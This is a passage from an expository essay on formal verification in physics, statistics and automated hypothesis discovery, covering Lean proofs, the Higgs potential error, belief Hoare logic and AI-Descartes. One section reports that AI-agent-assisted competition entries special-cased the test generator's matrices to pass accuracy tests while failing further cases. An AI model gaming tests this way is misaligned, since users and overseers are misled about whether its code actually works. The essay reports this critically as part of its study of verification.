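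In Lean, a physical assumption can be written as a hypothesis of a theorem or as an axiom. The `langmuir` theorem lists its assumptions as hypotheses, so a reader can see what the result depends on. The `axiom` command instead adds a statement to the logic itself. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage its use in physics, because two axioms that contradict each other would make every statement provable. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem applies to no system, but the rest of the library remains sound.

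Physics papers seldom separate their definitions from their assumptions and conclusions, and Krippendorf and colleagues think that working out what to formalise is often the hardest part. Physlib's contributors can test a definition by proving that it has the right symmetries and gives the right answer in known special cases. A common failure is a theorem with an impressive name that only restates a definition. For example, if a library defines force as mass times acceleration, a theorem called `newtons_second_law` is true by definition and doesn't constrain how objects move.

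Formal proof is particularly useful for claims about whole classes of models. A no-go theorem shows that no model meeting its hypotheses has a certain property, which a physicist couldn't establish by building a thousand models and failing to find an example. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) proves such theorems for grand unified theories, which merge three of nature's forces into one. Claude helped generate the Lean code, and the main results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code also makes the hypotheses explicit, which matters about as much as the proof because other physicists try to get around a no-go theorem by giving up one of its hypotheses.

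### An error in the two Higgs doublet model

The best evidence that such checks are worthwhile comes from a paper that few people doubted. The Standard Model of particle physics contains one Higgs field, which gives other elementary particles their mass. Its value at each point of space is a pair of complex numbers, called a doublet. The two Higgs doublet model, a popular extension, has two such fields, Φ₁ and Φ₂. A function V, the potential, assigns an energy density to each pair of values of Φ₁ and Φ₂.

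Physicists need V to be bounded below, meaning that it never falls below some fixed number, whatever the values of the fields. Otherwise the model would have no lowest-energy state, and the fields could release energy forever. V has 14 adjustable real parameters, and it is far from obvious which values keep it bounded below. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a criterion in a paper that became a standard reference.

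Twenty years later Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, showed that the criterion is wrong. The argument needs only school algebra once V is in the right form. V depends on the fields through four real numbers. One of them, K₀ = ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖², measures their overall size. The other three, divided by K₀, give a point k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) in the solid ball of radius 1, and every point of the ball occurs for some choice of fields. When K₀ is zero, so is V. Otherwise

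V = K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k),

where J₂ comes from the terms of V that are quadratic in the fields and J₄ from the quartic terms.

Hold k fixed and let K₀ grow. If J₄ is negative, V falls without limit, and the same happens if J₄ is zero and J₂ is negative. If J₄ is positive, completing the square gives

K₀·J₂ + K₀²·J₄ = J₄·(K₀ + J₂/(2J₄))² − J₂²/(4J₄).

When J₂ is negative, the bracket is zero at the positive size K₀ = −J₂/(2J₄), where V has its minimum value, −J₂²/(4J₄). When J₂ and J₄ are both nonnegative, V is never negative.

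For V to be bounded below, one floor, say −c, has to work for all k at once. The correct condition is therefore that there is a single number c ≥ 0 such that, for every k in the ball:

- J₄(k) ≥ 0, and
- wherever J₂(k) < 0, J₂(k)² ≤ 4c·J₄(k).

The 2006 argument used a simpler condition without c: at every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This guarantees a lower bound for each k, but the bounds can keep getting lower as k varies, so there may be no single bound that holds for every k.

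Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens:

V = 2·Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

Here Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) is the imaginary part of the inner product of the two fields. For this potential, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is never negative and is zero only when k₁ = 1. In a ball of radius 1, k₁ = 1 forces k₂ = 0, so J₂ is also zero and the 2006 condition holds.

Now take k₁ = 1 − δ², k₂ = −δ and k₃ = 0 for a small positive number δ. These points lie in the ball, with J₂ = −δ and J₄ = δ⁴, so the lowest value of V is −δ²/(4δ⁴) = −1/(4δ²). With δ = 0.1 that is −25, at K₀ = 500. With δ = 0.01 it is −2,500, at K₀ = 500,000. For any one k, V eventually turns upward, but as δ shrinks the low point gets deeper and further out, so V has no floor. (The proof in Lean uses a different family of fields to reach the same conclusion.)

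The simpler condition fails only at the boundary between stable and unstable potentials. If J₄ is positive throughout the ball, it has a positive minimum there, so a single c exists. A c also exists if J₂ is strictly positive wherever J₄ is zero, because J₂ is then also positive near those points. The condition can fail only if J₂ and J₄ are both zero at some point, as in the example at k₁ = 1.

The result checked in Lean is slightly narrower than the headline claim. Lean's kernel accepted a proof that some potential satisfies the 2006 condition but is unbounded below. The published Theorem 1 is a reworking of that condition. Tooby-Smith did not formalise the reworking, but readers can follow it in the original paper.

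Tooby-Smith found the error without looking for one, while adding the paper to Physlib in what was meant to be a routine exercise. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because it was mathematical in style and seemed unlikely to contain an error. It was also among the first research-level physics papers that anyone had tried to formalise. Tooby-Smith draws the worrying inference that the literature may contain many such errors. One case is not enough to estimate how common they are, but this paper wasn't chosen because it looked suspicious.

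The error probably did little damage. Many physicists test only the quartic part of the potential, and the error doesn't affect their conclusions. Tooby-Smith also doesn't expect it to have much effect on the 2006 paper's other results, such as those on particle masses.

### Computer algebra

Physicists have relied for decades on computer algebra systems such as Mathematica and Maple to simplify expressions, solve equations and evaluate integrals in long derivations. These systems give weaker assurance than a proof assistant's kernel because they normally return an answer without a proof that another program could check.

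Computer algebra systems apply many rules that hold only under conditions the output may not mention. For example, replacing √(x²) with x is correct for x = 3 but wrong for x = −3. In Mathlib, the theorem is √(x²) = |x|, and a user must prove that x is not negative to replace |x| with x.

Complex numbers make the problem worse. Every nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2πi, so the software has to pick one, which is called choosing a branch. With the usual choice, log(ab) = log a + log b fails for a = b = −1, because the left side is 0 and the right side is 2πi. A long calculation may involve hundreds of such choices, and a physicist who sees only the final formula can't tell where it stops being valid.

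The usual remedy is to plug in numbers and see whether both sides agree, but this can miss many errors. A physicist who tests √(x²) = x with masses and distances will use positive numbers, and so won't notice that the identity fails for negative x. In the Higgs example, someone could pick a thousand random values of k, compute the lowest value of V for each, and get a finite answer every time. The error is in going from "for each k" to "for all k together", which no finite sample can check.

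Two expressions can agree numerically to many decimal places without being equal. The integral of sin(x)/x from zero to infinity is π/2. It remains exactly π/2 when the integrand is multiplied by sin(x/3)/(x/3), then by sin(x/5)/(x/5), and so on through the odd numbers up to 13. Including the next factor, sin(x/15)/(x/15), makes the integral smaller than π/2 by about 0.00000000002, a difference that a numerical comparison to ten decimal places would miss.

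Computer algebra works well for generating candidate results that a proof assistant's kernel can then check. For example, factorising a large polynomial is hard, but checking the factors only requires multiplying them together, which is routine.

### Approximations, series and guesses

Physicists rarely solve their equations exactly, but a formal proof can accommodate an approximation if someone states a bound on the error. The textbook treatment of a pendulum replaces sin x by x for small angles. The equation sin x = x is false except at x = 0, but the inequality |sin x − x| ≤ |x|³/6 is true for every real x, and Lean can check it and whatever follows from it. Krippendorf and colleagues observe that physicists do not usually write such bounds down, and that formalisation would force them to.

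Series expansions need more care. Perturbation theory starts from a problem that someone can solve and adds corrections in powers of a small number g. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, the first few corrections agree superbly with experiment. Yet Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that the full series diverges, so that adding more and more terms eventually makes the answer worse. A simple integral behaves in the same way:

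∫₀^∞ e⁻ᵗ/(1 + gt) dt ≈ 1 − g + 2g² − 6g³ + 24g⁴ − …

In the integral's power series, the coefficient of gⁿ is n! with alternating sign. For g = 0.1, the integral is about 0.9156, and the first four terms give 0.914. The terms shrink in size until about the tenth and then grow, and the g³⁰ term is about 265. The series therefore has no sum, and a theorem that set it equal to the integral would be false. One can prove instead that stopping early leaves an error no larger than the first omitted term.

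That bound exists because the integral has an exact value to compare with the series. In quantum field theory, the exact quantity may be undefined. Lean could still check the algebra behind each coefficient, but without a definition of the exact quantity, nobody can state how far the series is from it.

Some famous steps have no error bound. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes how Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher studied phase transitions, such as the point at which a magnet loses its magnetism. They solved the problem in 4 − ε dimensions as an expansion in ε, then set ε = 1 to get a result for three dimensions. A proof assistant's kernel can verify the expansion. To verify the last step, it would need a theorem bounding the error at ε = 1, which the expansion doesn't supply.

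Sous's other example is a wavefunction that Robert Laughlin guessed in 1983 to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, an electrical effect in thin layers of electrons. The effect involves too many interacting particles to calculate directly, so Laughlin wrote down a function with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour. The work won him a Nobel Prize. Lean could confirm that the function has those properties, but many other functions have them too. We have reason to believe in Laughlin's because it accounts for experimental results.

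Sous thinks the hardest part of physics is finding the idealisation that leaves out almost everything about a problem except what matters. This choice comes before the formal derivation, where the idealisation appears as a premise, such as Langmuir's grid of identical sites. Lean can derive consequences from the premise and, if someone has also formalised a more detailed theory, check a bound on what the idealisation leaves out.

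### A theory that exists and a theory that is true

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. In *Yang-Mills Exists*, the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) explains that physicists used it successfully for decades with well-tested approximations and simulations, although nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory made mathematical sense, so mathematicians did not consider it shown to exist.

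A quantum field theory exists, in this sense, if it satisfies a list of axioms that mathematicians require of any such theory. This matters for formal checks because a theorem about "any theory that satisfies these axioms" applies to nothing if no such theory exists. Mathematical physicists had shown that simpler theories satisfy the axioms. Krippendorf and colleagues describe a recent Lean proof that the free scalar field in four dimensions, a theory in which particles never interact, satisfies them.

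On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results on quantum field theory, including a computer-checked proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. OpenAI had asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to organise a review. By 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the proof's Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

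Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that a computer had settled whether the proof was valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on, a fault that kernels do not check for.

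So pure Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. The Millennium Prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, and that part was still open in late November. Being well defined does not make the theory true of nature. It contains force carriers but no matter for them to act on, so it cannot fully describe the world. Physicists trusted the larger theories built on it before the proof, and still do, because their predictions match experiments.

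A theory can also be mathematically consistent but wrong. The simplest grand unified theory, proposed in 1974, predicts a rate of proton decay that experiments have since ruled out. A formal proof that the theory is consistent would not make that prediction correct.

*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026) concerns a construction, on a grid of points in space and time, for particles whose left- and right-handed forms respond differently to forces. Lean's kernel accepted all the formal proofs that accompany the paper, but the paper states that far more can go wrong in physics than a conclusion failing to follow from its assumptions. It also works through a similar construction in two dimensions to build confidence in the physical results.

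## Analysis code and statistical tests

Scientists compare theories with experiments by analysing data, and a program almost always does the arithmetic. For the pilot trial of the blood pressure drug, the script has to go through the 70 possible groups of four patients and report the share whose total fall is at least as large as the drug group's. The right answer is 1/70, or about 0.0143. Three kinds of mistake call for three different checks:

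- **Reporting:** The paper prints 0.00143 because someone misplaced the decimal point. Rerunning the script exposes the mistake.
- **Programming:** The programmer wrote "larger than" instead of "at least as large as". No group beats the drug group, so the script reports a p-value of 0, and so does every rerun. To find this mistake, someone has to compare the program with its specification.
- **Method:** There was no lottery, because the doctor gave the drug to the four patients who seemed most likely to improve. The program is correct and a rerun gives the same number, but the p-value means nothing because the test requires a lottery.

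### Rerunning the code

Rerunning the analysis code tests whether the program, given the data file, outputs the number reported in the paper. This requires no specification or knowledge of statistics, so a machine can do it unaided once it has the code, the data and the right software versions.

Some programs give different numbers each time they run. There are about 138 billion ways to pick 20 patients from a trial of 40, too many to go through, so the script would try perhaps 10,000 at random. If the exact p-value were 0.0143, the estimates would typically be off by about 0.001. To make the result reproducible, the programmer has to fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices.

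### Proving that a program meets its specification

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) traces program verification back to Alan Turing. In 1949 he proposed attaching statements to points in a program, so that people could check each one separately and combine them into a proof that the program is correct. Tony Hoare turned this approach into a logic in 1969. In his logic, a precondition states what must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition states what will be true if it finishes. Proving that it finishes requires a separate argument.

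The core of the trial's script could look like this:

```
count = 0
for group in groups_of_four:       # all 70 of them
    if total(group) >= observed:
        count = count + 1
p = count / 70
```

The precondition is that the file contains eight numbers and that `observed` is the drug group's total. The postcondition is that `p` is the fraction of the 70 groups whose total is at least `observed`.

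To prove something about a loop, the programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. Here the invariant is that `count` equals the number of groups examined so far whose total is at least `observed`. At the start both numbers are zero. Each pass examines one more group and adds one to `count` exactly when that group's total is at least `observed`. After the last pass the loop has examined all 70 groups, so the postcondition follows.

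The proof fails if the code uses `>` instead of `>=`. When the loop reaches the drug group itself, the total equals `observed`, so the group qualifies, but `count` does not increase.

Verification tools automate most of this work. They turn the annotated program into logical statements, called verification conditions, which together guarantee the postcondition. They then pass these statements to an SMT solver, a program that can automatically prove many formulas about numbers and data structures.

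Tests give weaker assurance than proofs because they cover only the inputs that someone tried. In summer 2026 the programmers' community GPU MODE held a competition for fast code to compute QR factorisations, which statistics packages use to fit regressions. A QR factorisation splits a matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and a triangular matrix R. Some entrants built their programs with AI coding agents. The winning program was 107 times as fast as the standard routine, and the top five passed every one of the competition's accuracy tests.

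Fountoulakis and colleagues ran those five programs on 1,050 further test cases, using the organisers' own test generator and accuracy requirements. The winner failed 155 cases and the others failed between 3 and 357, while the standard routine passed them all. Four of the five programs contained special code for the kinds of matrix the generator produces. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a certain pattern, factorised only 768 of their 1,024 columns.

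A QR factorisation, like the factorisation of a polynomial, is easy to check by multiplying the factors, up to rounding. The only way to confirm a p-value of 0.0143, however, is to count the groups again.

### Rounding errors

The proof about the loop assumed exact arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with about 16 significant digits, and round the result of each operation. The order of addition can therefore change the total. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. If the script adds up the drug group's falls in one order to compute `observed` and in another order inside the loop, the loop's total for that group can be slightly less than `observed`. The script would then report a p-value of 0 even with the correct `>=`.

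Rounding can also turn a nonzero result into zero. One textbook formula for the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For the numbers 100,000,001, 100,000,002 and 100,000,003, the variance is 2/3, but in standard double-precision arithmetic the formula gives exactly 0. A Lean proof could show that the formula is correct for real numbers, but a t-test that used the computed variance would still divide by zero.

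A proof about a floating-point program must therefore include an assumption about rounding. In the standard model, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most 2⁻⁵³ in size for double precision. The model does not hold when a result is too large or too close to zero for the format. A compiler that reorders the operations can also invalidate a proof about the original order. *Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model that understates rounding leads to false guarantees, while an overcautious one leads to error bounds too loose to be useful.

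In *Trusting Computations* (2012), Sylvie Boldo and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to bound the total error of a short C program that solves the one-dimensional wave equation. Part of the error arises because the program replaces continuous space and time with a grid. They proved that this part shrinks with the square of the grid spacing and of the time step, provided that the exact solution is smooth enough. The rest comes from rounding, and they got a useful bound on it only by showing that some of the rounding errors cancel. The proof took several months and more than 16,000 lines of Coq for a program of a few tens of lines.

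Such proofs should now take less work. *FloatLib* (2026) provides floating-point arithmetic in Lean, with proofs that its optimised routines match their full specifications. Fountoulakis and colleagues have used AI agents to write 1.7 million lines of Lean on numerical methods and related mathematics, although their error bounds still assume that no number is too large or too small to store. They found only 13 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib about the accuracy or convergence of numerical methods.

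### Belief Hoare logic

Even a verified program gives a meaningless p-value if the doctor chose who got the drug. Most statistical tests have requirements about how the data arose, and no program can confirm these from the data file alone. Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022), in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*, extended Hoare's logic so that the specification includes them. A judgment in their logic has the form

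{requirements} program {statistical belief}

and it means that if the requirements hold, running the program justifies the belief. Suppose a researcher uses a t-test to find out whether a drug changes average blood pressure:

- **Requirements:** The data are a sample from a population with a normal distribution, the researcher thinks that both a rise and a fall are possible, and nobody has run a test yet.
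- **Program:** `p := t_test(data)`
- **Statistical belief:** The average change is not zero, with p-value `p`.

The requirement about rises and falls guards against a common abuse of one-tailed tests. A one-tailed test checks for a change in only one direction, which halves the p-value if the change is in that direction. The logic allows this test only if the researcher already knows that a change in the other direction is impossible.

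Statistical belief has an exact definition. To believe a hypothesis with p-value p is to know that at least one of three things is true:

- the hypothesis holds;
- the sample was unluckily far from the population, to a degree that has probability p if the hypothesis is false;
- the population did not meet the test's requirements.

In this logic, a researcher knows something if it is true in every possible world that fits their observations. They observe the data and the history of tests, but not the whole population, so in some of these worlds the drug does nothing. In each of those, either the sample was unlucky or a requirement failed. The researcher therefore knows that at least one of three things is true: the drug works, the sample was unlucky, or a requirement failed. They do not know that the drug works, however small the p-value is.

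Under this definition, someone who knows that a requirement failed "believes" the hypothesis whatever the data show, because they know that at least one of the three things is true. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore put the requirements in the precondition and leave it to people to judge whether they hold. This means data analysis can be formally checked only on the assumption that the requirements hold. The logic also doesn't address whether hypothesis testing itself is valid, which statisticians still debate.

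Kawamoto and colleagues proved that the logic is sound, meaning that every judgment it can derive is true in their mathematical model of testing. But the model can differ from what statisticians mean, as one of the logic's rules for combining tests shows. Suppose a researcher compares drug 1 with drug 2 and gets a p-value of 0.01, then compares it with drug 3 and gets 0.6. For the claim that drug 1 differs from at least one of the others, the logic gives a p-value of at most 0.61, the sum of the two. For the claim that it differs from both, the logic gives at most 0.01, the smaller of the two.

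The second claim implies the first, so it can't have better support. The figure of 0.01 comes from calculating how surprising the data would be if all three drugs were equally good. That calculation ignores the possibility that drug 1 differs from drug 2 but not from drug 3. For a claim that both differences exist, researchers usually report the larger p-value, which is 0.6 here. The soundness theorem doesn't reveal the problem because it assumes the model's definition of a combined p-value.

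### Combining three p-values

Two tools apply the logic automatically. *StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) presents one for OCaml programs. The analyst annotates the code with the requirements and the resulting belief, and an SMT solver tries to prove the verification conditions. If it can't, the unproved condition points to what is missing. For example, StatWhy rejects a t-test program whose only stated requirement is a normal population. It accepts the program once the analyst adds that no earlier test has been run and that both a rise and a fall are possible.

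In July 2026, Tanaka and Kawamoto (2026), in *Why3-py*, extended the method to Python and to meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Both tools are fast enough for everyday use:

| Tool | Programs | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| StatWhy | Combinations of 2 to 10 hypotheses | About 9 seconds |
| StatWhy | Comparisons among 2 to 7 groups | 0.4 to 16 seconds |
| Why3-py | Meta-analyses of 2 to 30 studies | Under 8 seconds |
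| Why3-py | Comparisons among 2 to 7 groups | 10 to 94 seconds |

Tanaka and Kawamoto give the example of three independent studies that test whether a medicine is harmful and report p-values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. None of them is convincing alone. Fisher's method combines them into a single statistic:

X = −2 × (ln 0.1 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.3) = −2 × ln 0.006 ≈ 10.23

If the medicine is harmless, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and X follows a chi-squared distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, two for each study. The combined p-value is the probability of getting an X at least this large. With 6 degrees of freedom there is a simple formula for it, in which 5.116 is half of X:

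p = 0.006 × (1 + 5.116 + 5.116²/2) ≈ 0.115

The annotations in the example specify that the inputs are p-values, that the analyst is looking for an excess of small ones, and that harm in any of the three studies counts as a risk. Why3-py rejects the program, and the unproved conditions show that the analyst has not ruled out publication bias, the tendency for studies with significant results to be published more often than others. Python would output 0.115 without this warning.

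The omission matters because Fisher's method assumes that small p-values are no more likely to reach the analyst than large ones. Suppose studies with p-values above 0.3 are never published. If the medicine is harmless, the published p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, and three of them will have a product of 0.006 or less about 81% of the time. The published results would be almost no evidence of harm, but Fisher's method would still give a combined p-value of 0.115.

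To pass the check, the analyst adds a line stating that there was no publication bias. Why3-py then accepts the program whether or not the line is true, because it has no information about unpublished studies.

The extra line is still useful if someone reads it. A referee, for example, can ask how the analyst searched for unpublished studies. But Tanaka and Kawamoto point out that users can adapt ready-made lists of requirements instead of writing their own, so a hurried analyst could paste in a whole list without considering any of it. The papers on the two tools report worked examples and running times, but no trials of whether the tools reduce analysts' mistakes.

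Neither tool checks the statistical functions a program calls. Why3-py assumes that each function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, behaves as its formal description states. If a library function contained the `>` mistake from the trial script, an analysis that used it could still pass verification.

### P-hacking as a specification problem

P-hacking is running several tests and reporting the most favourable one as if it were the only one. In belief Hoare logic, it appears as a mismatch between a program and its specification. Kawamoto and colleagues show this with a program that runs a t-test on each of two datasets and reports the smaller p-value.

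Each time the program runs a test, the logic adds it to the history. The smaller p-value would be correct only if the history contained a single test, but it contains two, so StatWhy cannot prove the claim. It accepts the sum of the two p-values as an upper bound. If they were 0.04 and 0.6, the analyst could report 0.64 but not 0.04. This bound is much more conservative than the usual Bonferroni correction, which would double the smaller value and give 0.08.

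StatWhy can catch p-hacking only if its history includes every test, but the only evidence that the history starts empty is the analyst's declaration. Suppose a researcher tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes in a spreadsheet. The chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher then writes a script that tests only the best outcome and declares that no test came before it, the script passes.

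Other forms of p-hacking also leave no trace in the final script. A team can check the p-value after every ten patients and stop recruiting once it drops below 0.05, delete inconvenient patients' records before saving the data file, or try several reasonable analyses and submit the code for only one.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a design meant to prevent AI systems that test many hypotheses in sequence from leaving any test out of the record. Such a system can test a hypothesis only by calling one function, which always counts the test against an error budget.

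The budget follows a published procedure called LORD, which sets a separate significance threshold for each test. For test number t the threshold is

αₜ = γₜ·W₀ + (α − W₀)·(sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discoveries s)

where α is the target rate of false discoveries, W₀ is the part of the budget available at the start, and the γ's are fixed positive numbers that add up to at most 1. In one of Sargsyan's examples, α is 0.05, W₀ is 0.005, and the first two γ's are about 0.0535 and 0.0116. The first threshold is therefore 0.0535 × 0.005, or about 0.00027. The first hypothesis has a p-value of 0.00009, so it counts as a discovery and raises the next threshold to about 0.00247. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048. It would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold, but it fails this one.

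Sargsyan simulated 2,000 tests in which one hypothesis in ten was true. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, 41% of the reported discoveries were false. The LORD procedure reduced this to 1.1%, but it found only 29% of the real effects, compared with 64% for the fixed threshold.

Sargsyan also proved in Lean that, under LORD, the expected number of false discoveries is at most α times the expected number of all discoveries (counting a run with no discoveries as having one). That proof uses real numbers, but in floating point Sargsyan found a case in which a threshold exceeded the remaining budget by 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. A second proof, in SPARK, a language for verified software, shows that this can't happen for up to 10,000 tests if the settings leave a small margin. Sargsyan's own settings leave at least eight times the required margin.

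These guarantees depend on valid p-values. Sargsyan reports that the original version of the system used a t-test that treated overlapping portions of the same data as independent. When there was no real effect, this test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 37% of trials, compared with 4.9% for a valid replacement. In a case study of five proposed improvements to a classifier, the faulty test produced three "discoveries" with p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass even LORD's thresholds. With the valid test, the smallest of the five p-values was 0.125.

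The budget also covers only tests run through Sargsyan's function, so a researcher can still try hypotheses on the same data in another program and submit only the promising ones.

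## Choosing which hypothesis to test

A statistical test needs a hypothesis that someone has already chosen. Suppose an astronomer suspects that a planet's period, the time it takes to go round the Sun, grows with the square of its distance. Without any new observations, a program could check three things about this hypothesis:

- **Consistency:** Does it contradict a stated theory? It contradicts Newton's laws, which imply that the period grows with the distance to the power 1.5.
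- **Testable consequences:** Does it imply anything measurable? It implies that a planet four times as far out takes 16 times as long. Newton's laws imply 8 times.
- **Derivability:** Does it follow from the theory? It does not, since it contradicts it.

Consistency rules out very few hypotheses. The hypotheses that a new drug lowers blood pressure and that it raises blood pressure are both consistent with everything in physics. Derivability rules out many more, and the most ambitious attempts to automate the choice of hypothesis rely on it.

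### AI-Descartes

Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, presented a system that extracts formulas from data and then compares them with a theory. One of their test cases was Kepler's third law, which in modern form gives the period p of two bodies in orbit around each other:

p = 2π·√(d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)))

Here d is the distance between the bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and G is the gravitational constant. The user supplies measurements of p, d and the masses, along with a list of axioms:

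- The bodies circle a common centre of mass, at distances d₁ and d₂ from it, so m₁d₁ = m₂d₂ and d = d₁ + d₂.
- The gravitational force is F = Gm₁m₂/d².
- The centrifugal force is C = m₂d₂w², where w is the rate of rotation.
- The two forces balance, so F = C.
- The period is p = 2π/w.

Equating the forces gives w² = Gm₁/(d²d₂), and the first axiom gives d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Combining these gives w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³, and substituting w = 2π/p gives the law, p² = 4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)).

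AI-Descartes starts with the data, using symbolic regression to search for short formulas that fit it. These formulas are built from operations such as addition, division and square roots. A theorem prover then tries to derive each candidate from the axioms. In the Kepler test, it could not derive any of them, because noise in the measurements made the fitted constants slightly off, and such a formula does not follow from the axioms.

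The system therefore also measures how far each candidate is from the theory, by comparing its predictions with those of the formula that the axioms imply. Nobody has to write that formula down, because the axioms determine it. For pairs of stars, the candidate that fitted the data best was a complicated mix of fractions, powers and a square root, with a largest error of 0.15%. A simpler candidate, √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), had a largest error of 0.53% on the data. But the simpler one came within 0.08% of the theory's predictions, compared with 0.50% for the other, and it is almost exactly Kepler's law in units that make the constants disappear.

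For the planets of the solar system, the best candidate was √(0.1319d³), which leaves out the masses but works because the Sun vastly outweighs the planets. AI-Descartes widened the range of each variable tenfold and measured the formula's distance from the theory again. That distance grew as the masses increased, so the formula would fail for heavier bodies. An astronomer could learn this without observing such bodies, provided the axioms are right.

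The system derived one of its candidates in full, a formula equivalent to Langmuir's for the amount of gas on a surface. A rival formula had about a third as much error on the same data, but it predicts a negative amount of gas at low pressures. The prover ran out of time before producing a result for the rival.

### AI-Hilbert

AI-Descartes can only evaluate the formulas that its regression finds. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by using the data and the theory in a single search. The axioms and the law must be polynomial equations or inequalities. The system searches for a polynomial q such that "q = 0" fits the data and is as close as possible to something the axioms imply.

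If q is derivable, the system also returns a proof that is easy to check. Suppose the axioms are equations h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and so on. If q equals β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + … for some polynomials β₁, β₂, …, then q must be zero whenever all the axioms hold.

In the Kepler test, Cory-Wright and colleagues gave the system the correct axioms, which they wrote as five equations, and a false one based on the formula that AI-Descartes had found for planets. The system could use at most five of the six and had measurements of four pairs of stars. It dropped the false axiom and found the law Gm₁m₂p² = A, where p now stands for the period divided by 2π and A is short for m₁d₁d₂² + m₂d₁²d₂ + 2m₂d₁d₂². This is Kepler's third law in another form. With d = d₁ + d₂, the proof amounts to one identity:

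Gm₁m₂p² − A = −d₂²p²w²·(m₁d₁ − m₂d₂) − p²·(d²F − Gm₁m₂) + d²p²·(C − m₂d₂w²) + d²p²·(F − C) + A(wp + 1)·(wp − 1)

The last bracket in each of the five terms is zero by one of the axioms, so the left side is zero too. Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying it out.

The researchers knew that one of the six axioms was false, and they set the limit of five axioms themselves. Without that limit, the system could have used the contradiction between the false axiom and the others to derive a false law.

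AI-Hilbert can use theory in place of data, and it needs no measurements if its axioms are complete and correct. When Cory-Wright and colleagues removed the centre-of-mass axiom, the system needed 46 noise-free data points to recover Kepler's law, and with no axioms it needed 71.

The method can't directly handle theories that use integrals or limits, and it failed on problems that combined more than 15 variables with very long proofs. Users also have to decide how much weight to give agreement with the data, agreement with the theory and simplicity. When the three conflict, those weights help determine which law the method produces.

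In their later review of AI-driven discovery, Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that both systems work only for certain kinds of problem in the physical sciences. Biologists rely less on explicit quantitative laws, so they have fewer axioms to supply. Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for a ready-made theory. *ERBench* (2026) describes AI-Newton, which builds a theory from specific findings without supplied axioms. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) presents AI-Noether, which looks for missing axioms. Given Kepler's law and all the axioms except the one for gravity, it recovered the formula for the gravitational force.

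### Hypotheses that break with accepted theory

A revolutionary hypothesis will fail a test of whether it can be derived from accepted theory, because it contradicts that theory or goes beyond it. Kepler published his third law in 1619, but nobody could have derived it from accepted theory until Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687.

Einstein's formula for time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, is a harder case because it contradicts the earlier theory. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues replaced the axiom that light always travels at the same speed with a Newtonian one, in which light picks up extra speed from a moving source. The new axioms were consistent, but they implied that moving clocks do not slow down. A physicist who accepted only formulas derivable from those axioms would have rejected the correct one.

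AI-Descartes can compare the Newtonian and relativistic sets of axioms. It fitted formulas to measurements from atomic clocks. These formulas were incompatible with the Newtonian axioms, even over the range of speeds in the data, so the measurements were evidence for relativity. But someone first had to think of Einstein's axiom and add it to the system.

Programs such as AI-Noether can also propose axioms. Derivability is then not enough to separate good proposals from bad ones, since any hypothesis follows from a theory that includes it as an axiom. The choice needs another basis, such as a formal rule for selecting the best hypothesis from observations. Several philosophers have argued that no such rule can work for every subject.

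### Goodman's "grue"

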